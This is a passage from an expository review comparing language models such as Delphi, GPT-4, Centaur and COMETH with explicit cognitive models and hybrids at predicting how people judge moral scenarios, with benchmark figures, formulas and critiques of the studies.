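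Delphi was less reliable when the unfamiliar element was a number. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists Delphi's verdicts on buying Christmas presents for one's own children. Spending $15 was "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million were both "okay", and only $15 billion was "wasteful". Hank's formula also has trouble with large sums, but a researcher can see from the equation how its output will change as the sum grows, whereas Delphi has to be tested on each amount.

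Delphi also makes some mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", an unusual query that a person can easily reason through but Delphi can get wrong. They built a second version to catch such errors. It splits a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten written principles such as "do not kill". It then looks for the final judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. The second version was 3.7 points more accurate than the first on morally charged queries taken from Delphi's public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary Norm Bank cases.

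Learning from examples only partly keeps researchers' values out, because somebody still chooses the examples and the people who judge them. The Norm Bank's judgments come mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India was "it is normal", although many people there find it offensive. In a test of about 8,000 statements that some group has a human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property", Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent overall and about 6 percent of those concerning groups defined by wealth or class. Changing "have" to "should have" cut the overall rate to 0.2 percent, so some of Delphi's answers may have described the world as it is. If a model is meant only to predict what people say, reproducing a prejudice that its respondents share would not count as an error.

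### A correlation of 0.95, and a reply

GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, which is more striking because the model had no dedicated set of moral judgments to learn from, as Delphi did. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, took their scenarios from five published papers. They used 16 scenarios with known human ratings as examples, and the model rated the other 464 on a scale from very immoral to very moral. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, each prompt contained four of the 16 examples, picked at random. The test was therefore not zero-shot, but 16 examples is far fewer than Delphi's 1.7 million.

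Within one of the five sources, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for men and women and for different age groups. To check whether the model had memorised the scenarios, the researchers examined how it completed the opening words of each one. They concluded that it had not, though this check mainly catches verbatim recall.

GPT-3.5 also outperformed Delphi in this study, although Delphi did better on the Norm Bank. Each system may have done better on the task that suited it. Delphi learned to attach labels and short comments to brief descriptions, while GPT-3.5 had been shown examples of the numerical ratings that Dillion and colleagues wanted.

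Dillion and colleagues were more cautious about their result than many who cite it. They called it an anecdote and suggested that moral judgment might be unusually easy to predict, because much of it depends on whether a story has someone acting on purpose, some damage and a vulnerable victim, which a language model may find easy to detect. GPT-3.5 did worse when intuitions conflicted. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. A predictor would be most useful in such cases, because people's judgments of something like an unprovoked assault are easy to guess.

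They also warned that a language model can stand in for only one participant. It is trained on text from millions of people but tends to produce a single, typical opinion. A good match with average ratings is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict an acceptability share, which depends on how people differ.

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier scenarios were among the five sources, later led the comparison that found clear gaps between the models' and people's ratings in 52 of 60 situations, despite high correlations. The models were text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 version that Dillion and colleagues had used, and the newer GPT-4o. Ohio State University reports that the models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

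If a model only exaggerates, its ratings are easy to correct. Suppose every rating is 1.5 times as far from neutral as the human average. The ratings then correlate perfectly with the human averages, and dividing each distance by 1.5 removes the error. A researcher needs only a few human answers to find that number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. One used only 16 distinct scores for the 60 situations, and the other used even fewer. Rescaling cannot separate two situations with the same score, so a researcher who wanted finer predictions would have to get more information from the model, perhaps by asking it repeatedly or by using the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

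### Centaur against the specialists

Unlike Delphi and GPT-3.5 in these studies, Centaur was compared with explicit cognitive models, though mostly outside morality. Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, and added new parameters equal to 0.15 percent of that number. They trained only the new parameters, using transcripts of experiments with about 60,000 participants. They scored the model's predictions of participants' choices during training, but not its predictions of the instructions or other text.

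They scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made. The score is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is that probability, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.57.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
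| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added to a gambling task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first row averages over many experiments, and Centaur beat the explicit model in all but one of them. Some of those models come from decades of work on how people gamble, learn from rewards or sort things into categories. Centaur's lead shows that people's choices contain regularities that the specialists' formulas did not capture, which is probably the best argument for learned predictors in any of these studies. The third row shows how an explicit model performed on a novel task. The model was fitted to a task with two options and scored 0.98 when people had three, compared with about 1.10 for random guessing.

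The comparison favored Centaur in two ways, however. Centaur's input included everything a participant had done so far in the session, so it could adapt to personal habits, while the explicit models used the same constants for everybody. A study like Hank's, which aims to predict how a group will answer about an unfamiliar story, may have no such history to use. For the new tasks, the researchers also fitted each explicit model to the most similar experiment in the training data and made no further changes, whereas a cognitive scientist would normally revise a formula when the number of options changed.

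Centaur's success also may not extend to language models in general. Without the extra training, Llama did slightly worse than the explicit models on familiar experiments and on the magic-carpet experiment. Model size mattered too, since a version of Centaur built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama generalised less reliably to unfamiliar experiments.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six kinds of experiment that were absent from its training data. One tested moral judgment, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. They report that Centaur predicted people's choices well in all six, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so less consistently.

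This is evidence that training on non-moral choices can help a language model predict moral ones, but not that Centaur beats an explicit model of moral judgment. The explicit models that Binz and colleagues name cover categories, gambles and learning from reward, not moral judgment. Their method for the new tasks also could not have fitted an explicit moral model, because the training data included no moral experiments. The dilemmas may not have been new to Llama either, since the Moral Machine results appeared in 2018.

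Models without Centaur's training on human choices tend to exaggerate human preferences in these dilemmas. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, GPT-4 models usually favoured the same side as people, but more strongly. The study measures each preference by how much more likely one kind of character is to be saved than another. For humans over animals, and for larger groups over smaller ones, the figure was 0.6 for people and above 0.9 for GPT-4 models. The preference based on gender was 0.1 for people and 0.4 for the models.

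### Prediction and explanation

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, a claim that has drawn more criticism than the model's scores. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse its supporters of an "ascription fallacy", inferring from a machine's humanlike answers that it produces them in a humanlike way. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so one would expect close agreement if the training succeeded, whatever goes on inside the network.

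Da Pelo and colleagues supported this with an experiment on the two-step task, in which people make two choices in a row to find treasure, as in the magic-carpet story. They gave information about how the task works to other language models that had no special training on it. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, with no statistically significant difference. Binz and colleagues had also reported that activity inside Centaur matched brain scans better than activity inside Llama. Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without task-specific training could also match brain activity closely.

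These findings weaken the claim that Centaur's training uncovered something special about human thought. They weaken the case for language models as predictors less, and may even strengthen it. If an ordinary model with a good description of the task can predict nearly as well as one trained on ten million choices, prediction could require less training on human choices than Centaur's designers supposed.

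The criticism still matters for novel cases. A model that follows the same steps as people should stay accurate when a situation changes, because the steps still apply. If a model relies on some other regularity, it will be accurate only while that regularity holds, and nobody can tell in advance when it will fail. An explicit model's formula can also fit for the wrong reasons, but critics can read the formula and design a case to expose the mistake.

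Binz and colleagues used the language model Centaur to improve an explicit model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, describe the participants' strategy in words. According to its description, people counted the positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formula, which had a misfit of 181.7 on the Akaike scale, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

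The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which reduced the misfit to 71.7. The new formula predicted as well as Centaur and was easy to read.

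The same procedure could be used for subjects other than products. A researcher could compare a language model's predictions about Hank with those of the bargaining formula, and look for a missing variable in the stories where only the language model is right. This would work only if the language model predicted human answers better than the formula did. The researcher would also need real human answers to tell which of the two was right.

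### What better models may and may not fix

Most of the models in these studies are much weaker than those in use in December 2026. GPT-3.5 is about four years old, Centaur's base model dates from 2024, and Delphi's is older than either. The scores of these older models are weak evidence of the limits of current models, especially where the errors came from misreading a story or failing to combine several facts.

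Exaggeration and false certainty may be harder to correct. In the Moral Machine study, the strength of GPT-4's preferences hardly changed between the March 2023 and January 2024 versions. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports similar evidence from more recent work. Researchers led by a team at Penn State asked leading language models to choose between patients who needed the same donated kidney, then compared the answers with those people had given in earlier studies. The models prioritized very different attributes than people did and showed little of the indecision that people express in hard cases.

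Results from the law are somewhat more encouraging. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, which is close to asking what most people would find acceptable. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) describes a study in which Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel compared chatbots' judgments of reasonableness with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas, but the researchers also found worrying trends.

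A more capable model may interpret a kidney case perfectly and still give the same answer every time, because chatbots are usually designed to give a good answer, not to reproduce the spread of opinion among people. Asking for the percentage of people who would approve might help, but GPT-4's estimates of these percentages were often far off on the rule-breaking stories.

The argument from coverage also needs more testing, given its importance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that researchers had mainly checked whether models match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. But language models are appealing because they can handle cases nobody has curated. The Reddit dilemmas that Russo and colleagues gathered are a closer test of that ability.

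## The case for combining the two, tested on rule-breaking

Hank's formula gives graded forecasts but can't read a story, while a language model can read almost any story but tends to give verdicts with far too much confidence. Some of the researchers behind the explicit models, including Sydney Levine and Joshua Tenenbaum, have therefore tried to combine the two. A theory of moral judgment can supply questions for the language model to answer before giving a verdict, features for it to rate, or the formula that turns those ratings into a forecast. Most of the evidence on how well these combinations work comes from one collection of 148 stories about breaking rules.

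### Three rules and their exceptions

Jin and colleagues named the collection MoralExceptQA, for "moral exception question answering". It covers only three rules and varies the circumstances around each, whereas Delphi's training set covers a very wide range of acts. A model that has learned from text that jumping a queue is rude still has to determine whether a diabetic customer may do it to get sugar.

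Sixty-six of the stories are about waiting in line, including deli, airport and bathroom cases from the queue study and newer ones about schoolchildren lining up for a snack. Another 54 are versions of the Hank story. The remaining 28 are about a summer camp that has banned cannonballing into its pool. Jin and colleagues made up this last rule, so people have to work out its exceptions instead of relying on custom.

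The pool stories separate the wording of a rule from its purpose. In half the stories, the camp banned cannonballs because the splashes ruined the art in a tent beside the pool, and in the other half because the noise distracted the children in the tent. The same 14 events appear under both versions. In one, a girl is so small that her cannonballs make a big splash but no loud noise. She breaks the rule as worded in both versions, but she defeats its purpose only if the camp was worried about splashing.

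| Rule | Story | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in line | A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours goes to the front | 5% |
| Waiting in line | A diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar orders first | 88% |
| Waiting in line | A girl who already has her snack goes to the front to bring the teacher water | 79% |
| Property | Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter for $10,000 | 8% |
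| Property | Hank paints over the mural to save his son's life | 87% |
| Pool (splash ban) | The small girl cannonballs | 32% |
| Pool (splash ban) | A child cannonballs after rain has already ruined the art | 70% |
| Pool (noise ban) | A girl cannonballs to escape a bee | 70% |

The pool figures are average scores, not the shares of respondents who found an act acceptable. The researchers scored the four possible answers as 1 ("definitely OK"), 0.75 ("maybe OK"), 0.5 ("maybe not OK") and 0.25 ("definitely not OK"). No story can score below 0.25, so the small girl's 32 percent means that at least 73 percent of respondents said "definitely not OK". A story that everyone called "maybe not OK" would score 0.5, so the majority verdict is doubtful for stories near the middle.

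Most people allowed the exception in half the queue stories, half the pool stories and about a fifth of the Hank stories.

### Theory as a list of questions

According to the contractualist theory behind these stories, people deciding whether to allow an exception ask what the rule is for, whether breaking it here would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Jin and colleagues turned this into a prompt called MoralCoT, for "moral chain of thought". In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and asked it six questions about each story:

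1. Does the action violate any rule?
2. What is the reason for the rule?
3. Who is affected by the action?
4. Who will be worse off, and by how much?
5. Who will be better off, and by how much?
6. Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?

The model answers one question at a time, and each answer is added to the prompt for the next question. The final question asks whether, taking all of this into account, the action was OK. The researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". They took the likelier word as its verdict and the probability of "yes" as its prediction of the share of people who judged the action acceptable.

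These questions leave out part of the theory, namely whether this particular act would defeat the rule's purpose and what the people affected would agree to. The sixth question is closer to a cost-benefit calculation than to an imagined bargain.

MoralCoT raised InstructGPT's weighted F1 from 53.9 to 64.5. The best earlier system, a version of Delphi with 200,000 extra training situations, scored 58.3. Jin and colleagues took the gain as a sign that predicting flexible judgments may require modelling human reasoning.

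The other scores support this less well. Accuracy rose only from 64.4 to 66.1 percent. InstructGPT alone refused nearly every exception, and 98.5 percent of its errors were refusals of exceptions that most people allowed. With MoralCoT, that share fell to 67 percent. These figures imply that the prompt led the model to allow about 18 more of the exceptions that most people allowed, but also about 16 more that most people rejected. These gains and losses nearly cancel out in accuracy, while the overall change raises F1.

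Most of the improvement came from one rule. F1 rose from 42.4 to 62.1 on the queue stories, but only from 50.5 to 54.0 on the pool stories and from 70.0 to 70.7 on the Hank stories. Always answering "no" scores 70.6 on the Hank stories, so the prompt added almost nothing there. Virtual bargaining was designed for these cases.

MoralCoT also did not improve the graded forecasts. Its mean absolute error was 0.38, the same as InstructGPT's without the prompt and worse than the 0.26 reported for always answering "no". Jin and colleagues also report cross-entropy, the measure used for Centaur, which depends on the probability a forecast gave to each person's actual answer. Giving "yes" a probability of zero for every story would produce an infinite cross-entropy, since some people did say yes. The reported value for always answering "no" is 0.70, close to the 0.69 that a forecast of 50 percent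 for every story would get, so the researchers probably scored this baseline as a forecast near 50 percent. If so, MoralCoT's forecasts were further from people's answers than an uninformed forecast of 50 percent for every story.

MoralCoT's cross-entropy was 3.20, about twice the 1.59 of InstructGPT alone. Writing out the six answers seems to have made the model's final answers more certain but not much more accurate.

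Training on moral opinions did not solve the problem either. The original Delphi had an F1 of 48.5, and 97.7 percent of its errors were refusals to allow an exception. On the queue and Hank stories, it had the same F1 as always answering "no", so it apparently refused every exception. Yet Delphi had changed its verdict on killing a bear when the purpose of the killing changed. The MoralExceptQA stories average 52 words, and the detail that justifies an exception may be a single phrase, which could make it easier to miss.

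### Where InstructGPT went wrong

To find out why InstructGPT failed, Jin and colleagues asked it some of the smaller questions that the original studies had asked people. It did better than random guessing at judging how much harm an act would do (an F1 of 55 against 35) and how much benefit it would bring (44 against 27). But it did slightly worse than guessing at judging whether the act was consistent with the rule's purpose (37 against 42).

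That last result depended heavily on the wording. When the question was whether a child had already waited the proper amount of time for a snack, InstructGPT matched people's answers 7 percent of the time. For the deli, airport and bathroom lines, the question was simply whether the person had already waited in line once, and InstructGPT matched them 83 percent of the time. The model may have had less trouble with purposes in general than with judging what counts as a proper wait.

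Its estimates for the Hank stories were also poor. People estimated, on average, that Hank would want at least $800 to let a stranger paint his own mailbox blue, while InstructGPT estimated $1. It estimated $1 million each for breaking the windows, painting the house, demolishing it, smearing the steps with dog mess and painting over the daughter's mural. Under Hank's formula, these numbers would make painting the house blue as serious as demolishing it.

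The human averages are an imperfect target. The average for the mural was about $10 billion, which a single answer of $1 trillion among the 100 respondents could produce. But InstructGPT did much better on ordinary prices, such as the price of a cup of coffee. Jin and colleagues think it did poorly when a cost involved several people or included sentimental value.

When asked to explain verdicts it had given without the six questions, InstructGPT misstated the facts in only 7 percent of cases. But 79 percent of the time, it cited the rule without mentioning what was unusual about the situation. In the story where rain had already ruined the art, its explanation for answering no was that the child was "still breaking the rule". The explanations also left out an average of 39 percent of the people affected.

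This is reasonable evidence for asking a model about purposes and about everyone affected, since its unprompted answers often left out both. It is weaker evidence that asking is enough, because the model also got many of the smaller questions wrong, and an error in any of the six answers stays in the text on which it bases its verdict.

### Theory as features, and as the formula

Kwon and colleagues built three hybrid models in which GPT-4 rates the features of a story but never gives a verdict. The models rely on existing theory to different degrees.

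The version that uses the least theory lets GPT-4 choose the features:

1. GPT-4 reads all the stories about one rule and lists the facts that matter most for whether the acts are acceptable. For Hank, one of these was whether anyone had threatened him or his family.
2. It picks a format for each fact, which can be yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or an ordinary number.
3. In a separate conversation for each story, it gives a value for every fact, or "n/a" if the fact is unknown or does not apply.
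4. A program collects the values and replaces each "n/a" with the average for that fact.
5. A linear regression, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, finds the weights that best reproduce people's answers.

Another version takes its features from the psychologists' studies, so GPT-4 skips the first two steps. For the pool, the features are whether the act will distract the children, whether it will ruin the art, how much it helps someone else, and how much the child needed to do it. GPT-4 picks an answer such as "maybe yes", which the program converts to 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. A regression again finds the weights.

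The most theory-driven version keeps the psychologists' features but passes their values to an explicit model instead of a regression. It uses the bargaining formula for Hank's stories and the preference network for the queue stories. The 28 pool stories have no formula, so it still uses a regression for them.

Suppose a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to paint his neighbour's front door, and GPT-4 estimates that undoing the damage would cost $600. With the illustrative constants from the earlier example (γ = 0.002 and β = 2), the exponent is −0.002 × (1,000 − 2 × 600) = 0.4, so the model forecasts that 40 percent of people will approve. If GPT-4 had estimated $60, the forecast would have been 85 percent. A researcher who then found that only 40 percent approved could see that the $60 estimate was the likely cause of the error, but would have no such estimate to check if GPT-4 had been asked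 only for a verdict.

The researchers sort the stories by rule in advance, which gives all three versions help they would not have in ordinary use. Kwon and colleagues say it remains an open question how a system could choose the right explicit model for a new case by itself.

### Better forecasts, but no better verdicts

Kwon and colleagues compared the hybrids with GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with MoralCoT, and GPT-4 with an automatic chain-of-thought prompt. They also ran the explicit models on feature ratings from people instead of from GPT-4, to see how much error came from GPT-4's ratings. The InstructGPT scores come from Jin and colleagues.

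| | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% | 0.38 | 1.59 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 64.5 | 66.1% | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 83.2 | 84.3% | 0.29 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 with MoralCoT | 67.0 | 72.1% | 0.37 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4 with automatic chain of thought | 77.1 | 79.6% | 0.33 | 4.58 |
| Hybrid: GPT-4's features, regression | 83.6 | 83.3% | 0.10 | 0.57 |
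| Hybrid: theorists' features, regression | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Hybrid: theorists' features, explicit model | 84.3 | 84.1% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Human-rated features, explicit model | 88.3 | 88.1% | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The hybrids predicted the majority's verdict no more often than GPT-4 alone, but they predicted the share of people giving each verdict far more accurately, with a mean absolute error of about 0.10 instead of 0.29. There is little room for further improvement, since chance variation in the human answers can by itself produce an error of about 0.05.

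GPT-4 on its own was overconfident, as its cross-entropy of 3.92 shows. That score corresponds to a typical probability of 0.02 for the answer a person gave, compared with about 0.58 for the hybrids. GPT-4 usually favored the majority's answer but assigned almost no probability to the minority's.

In a 2023 workshop version of the study, Kwon and colleagues reported that their method beat the previous best F1 score, set by InstructGPT with MoralCoT, by 20 points. GPT-4 alone beats that score by almost 19 points, so the newer language model accounts for nearly all of the improvement and the hybrid design for about one point.

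It is also unclear whether the hybrids and GPT-4 were tested on the same stories. The unrounded accuracies in the last four rows are 83.33, 84.13, 84.13 and 88.10 percent. These match 105, 106, 106 and 111 correct answers out of 126, but none matches a whole number of correct answers out of 148. The figure for GPT-4 alone, an average over four wordings of the question, is consistent with 148 stories. The hybrids' scores may therefore leave out 22 stories. Leaving them out could hardly explain such a large drop in error, but it would make differences of one or two percentage points in accuracy meaningless.

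Among the three hybrids, replacing GPT-4's features with the theorists' improved the result by one story, if 126 is the right total, and replacing the regression with the explicit models didn't improve it at all. These results support separating the reading of a story from the judging of it. They give much less support to the idea that the judging needs a psychological theory, because an ordinary regression on GPT-4's own list of features did about as well.

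Theambination in the last row, human-rated features with explicit models, did best. But the table has no row that combines human ratings with a regression, so the advantage may come entirely from the ratings. The explicit models do have other merits. The bargaining formula has only two constants, each with a plain meaning, and it fixes in advance how a larger offer affects the forecast. A regression has a separate weight for every feature and will fit whatever pattern the answers contain.

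Fitting may also explain part of the hybrids' lower error, since the regression weights were fitted to people's answers and GPT-4 on its own was given none.

### A prompt that stopped helping

MoralCoT raised InstructGPT's F1 by more than ten points but lowered GPT-4's by 16, and the automatic chain-of-thought prompt lowered GPT-4's by six. One possible reason is that InstructGPT rejected almost every exception, so any prompt that made it accept more would have improved its F1. GPT-4 was already right about five times in six, so MoralCoT's questions had more chances to introduce errors than to correct them.

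Studies of other moral tests disagree about whether such prompts help. In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), a model got 57 percent of a set of moral scenarios right when it answered directly, and did worse when asked to reason in steps. Its accuracy rose above 80 percent when the prompt included human-written worked examples. Jin and colleagues also tried giving InstructGPT examples, but dropped them because the results depended too much on the choice and order of examples.

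Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, found more consistent benefits. They tested 12 open-source models on four collections of moral questions. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points compared with asking only for a verdict. Adding a psychological theory of values and an ethical theory centred on care raised it by 3.7 points over the same baseline, so the two theories contributed almost nothing beyond the request for reasons. The best prompt, which asked the model to reason from first principles and named no moral theory, raised accuracy by 7.3 points. Even this gain may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose their prompts by trying many on two of the models and the same four collections.

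The most recent comparison, *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 prompting methods on four families of language models. Short prompts built around examples did better than complex multi-stage reasoning prompts, which are closer to MoralCoT.

Across these studies, giving a language model a list of questions is the least dependable way to add theory to it. The effect varies with the model and the test, and the list can make overconfidence worse. The hybrids avoid that problem because the language model never outputs its confidence in the verdict.

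### Later models on the same stories

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 newer open-weight models on MoralExceptQA in *One Model, Many Morals*, which they later updated with models from 2026. They prompted the models to reason step by step and give a yes-or-no verdict. On the original English stories, weighted F1 ranged from 53 to 86 and averaged 72.

Two Qwen3.5 models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 2 billion, share the top score of 86, slightly above the scores of GPT-4 and the hybrids. But the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 63. These uneven results suggest that the score depends on how a model happens to respond to the prompt as well as on how well it understands the stories. The collection has also been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen it in training.

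Farid and colleagues also translated the stories into five other languages. The larger of the two top models scored 86 in English but only 35 in Hindi, although the researchers' checks suggested that the translations largely kept the meaning. Hybrids that use a language model to read the story could have the same problem.

These scores cover only verdicts, so they don't show whether newer models are better at predicting how divided people are. There appear to be no published mean absolute errors on this set for models newer than GPT-4, and no scores of any kind for the leading closed models of 2026. It is therefore unknown whether the hybrids would still have their main advantage when compared with current systems.

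### The lake, and estimates that are too accurate

Kwon and colleagues ran a second experiment on the overfishing story, where no rule about the new hook exists yet. GPT-4 estimated how many people were interested in the hook and how well things would go if all of them used it. The universalization formula then computed the forecast from these estimates.

| | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Correlation |
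|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 50% | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Hybrid: GPT-4's estimates, formula | 100% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Human estimates, formula | 100% | 0.06 | 0.96 |

Here the hybrid improved the verdicts as well as the forecasts, so this is better evidence for an explicit formula than the rule-breaking stories provide. But it comes from a single scenario, and the formula was taken from a study of that same scenario.

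The human answers in this test probably also describe only some people. Kwon and colleagues say that GPT-4 alone was completely unresponsive to the features that mattered, although the correlation of 0.66 suggests that its probabilities shifted a little. If its verdict never changed and was right half the time, most people must have disapproved in half the cases. That could not have happened in the full sample of the original study, where 55 percent approved regardless of how many people wanted the hook. So the comparison seems to use the 27 percent whose answers depended on the number, the group Levine and colleagues used to fit the formula. The hybrid may predict that group well and still be wrong about the share of all people who approve.

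The hybrid's error was 0.13, compared with 0.06 when the formula used human estimates of how well things would go. The hybrid did worse because GPT-4's estimates were correct, while the formula was designed to work with people's less accurate ones. GPT-4's estimates stayed level while the lake could support the hooks and dropped once there were too many, whereas people's began to fall as the number of hooks approached the limit.

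Suppose a lake can support seven hooks and six people each want to use one. GPT-4 would estimate that nothing is lost, so *U(6)* is 10 and, with the illustrative constants used earlier for the lake (τ = 0.5, β = −1 and *U(0)* = 10), the forecast is 0.73. If people felt uneasy about being so close to the limit and rated the outcome at 7, the exponent would be 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and the forecast would be 0.38. The forecast based on GPT-4's estimate would therefore be too high, even though the estimate was correct about the fish.

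Kwon and colleagues don't know why people's estimates fall early, and describe this as a gap in the understanding of human cognition. People might doubt that the limit is exact, or want a margin of safety. Either would be sensible for a real lake, even though the story states the limit precisely.

A similar difference appeared in the Hank stories, where GPT-4's estimates of the cost of undoing the damage were close to the true costs and people's were often too high. This might simply be because people were asked about something else. In the original study, they said how much money Hank would want before he let someone damage his property, which can include annoyance and sentimental value as well as repairs. If the human figures came from that question, they don't show that people overestimated the repair bill.

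A researcher could fix that kind of mismatch by rewording the request to GPT-4, for example by asking what the neighbour would demand instead of what the repairs would cost. The lake case is harder to fix. A researcher could ask GPT-4 how a typical person would rate each outcome, but could check its answers only against ratings from real people, which would require a new survey for every new kind of case.

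## How much the result depends on access to human judgments

For the rule-breaking stories, the hybrids were far more accurate than GPT-4 alone at predicting the share of people who judged the act acceptable. But Kwon and colleagues had fitted the hybrids to people's answers, while GPT-4 had no answers to learn from. The hybrids may have done better because they separate reading a story from judging it, or because they had information about the respondents. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, because the hybrids differed from GPT-4 in both ways.

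### What fitting alone can do

A language model can also learn from human answers without any theory of morality. The cheapest way is to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its probabilities so that they match how often people agree. A standard formula is

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\log\frac{p}{1-p})}}$$

Here *p* is the language model's original probability that an act is acceptable, and *p′* is the adjusted one. The researcher chooses the constants *a* and *b* to fit a sample of human answers. A value of *b* below 1 pulls every forecast towards one half, and *a* shifts them all up or down. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.3, a forecast of 0.98 becomes 0.76 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.24.

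Suppose four stories have acceptability shares of 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10. A language model forecasts 0.98 for the first two and 0.02 for the others. It gets every verdict right, but its mean absolute error is 0.23. Recalibration with the constants above cuts the error to 0.10 without changing any verdict.

The hybrids showed much the same pattern, with smaller errors than GPT-4 but no better verdicts. Recalibrating GPT-4 might therefore have closed much of the gap in error, though these invented stories can't show how much. Kwon and colleagues don't report testing this.

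It is also unclear whether the hybrids were tested on stories that had not been used to fit them. Kwon and colleagues describe training the regressions but do not mention setting any stories aside, and they refer readers to an online appendix for the code and fuller results. The hybrids' accuracy figures are consistent with a total of 126 stories, which is too many for an ordinary test set drawn from 148. That total could come from cross-validation, in which each story is held out in turn, or from scoring the hybrids on the stories used to fit them.

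Testing a regression on its own training stories can make it look considerably more accurate than it is. The theorists' regression for the pool used four main features and had only 28 stories. Four features unrelated to people's answers would still appear to explain about 15 percent of the variation among 28 stories. The bargaining formula has only two constants, so it can't fit chance patterns as closely. If the scores do come from the training stories, the formula's near tie with the regression is a little more impressive than it looks.

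### COMETH and its 300 scenarios

COMETH is a more recent hybrid whose designers did hold cases out. For *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used GPT-4 to help write 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, stealing, joining an illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying out of self-interest. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario had about 17 judges.

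COMETH first sorts the scenarios by action. Within each action, it then groups together scenarios that drew similar answers, and Morlat and colleagues call each group a moral context. To decide whether a scenario belongs in a context, COMETH computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

$$D = \sum_{r} S(r)\,\log\frac{S(r)}{C(r)}$$

*S(r)* is the share of people who gave answer *r* to the scenario, and *C(r)* is the share who gave that answer across the context. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. The scenario joins the context with the lowest divergence if that divergence is below 0.12, and otherwise starts a new context. COMETH also merges two contexts when they have become nearly the same by a related measure.

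In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. Of 17 judges, three blamed the farmer, four were neutral and ten supported him. One context had average shares of 0.08 for blame, 0.33 for neutral and 0.59 for support. The divergence between the judges' shares and these averages is about 0.06, so the scenario fits that context. If ten people had blamed the farmer and three had supported him, the divergence would have been about 0.87.

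A new scenario has no human answers, so COMETH has to infer its context from the text. A language model reads the groups and lists five descriptive features for each, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night". It then marks which of these features each scenario has. A fitting procedure chooses the feature weights that make the scenarios' known contexts most probable. COMETH predicts the most common answer in whichever context scores highest. For the farmer, the correct context scored highest, but its probability was only 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the runner-up.

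### Where COMETH's advantage comes from

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH gave the most common human answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the same language models asked directly. Their detailed results suggest a smaller difference in moral prediction. The direct answers average 44 percent across all models and prompts, and drop to about 30 percent only after one subtracts replies that were not one of the three permitted words. Subtracting them is reasonable because the 44 percent seems to include such replies as correct answers, since Llama 3.1 8B has a perfect score for euthanasia on a prompt where none of its replies were valid. But the resulting 30 percent partly measures how well small models follow formatting instructions.

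Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and is the largest of the three models, always produced answers in the right format, so it is the best one for comparing the two methods. The table averages its results over the different prompts.

| Action | Qwen asked directly | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
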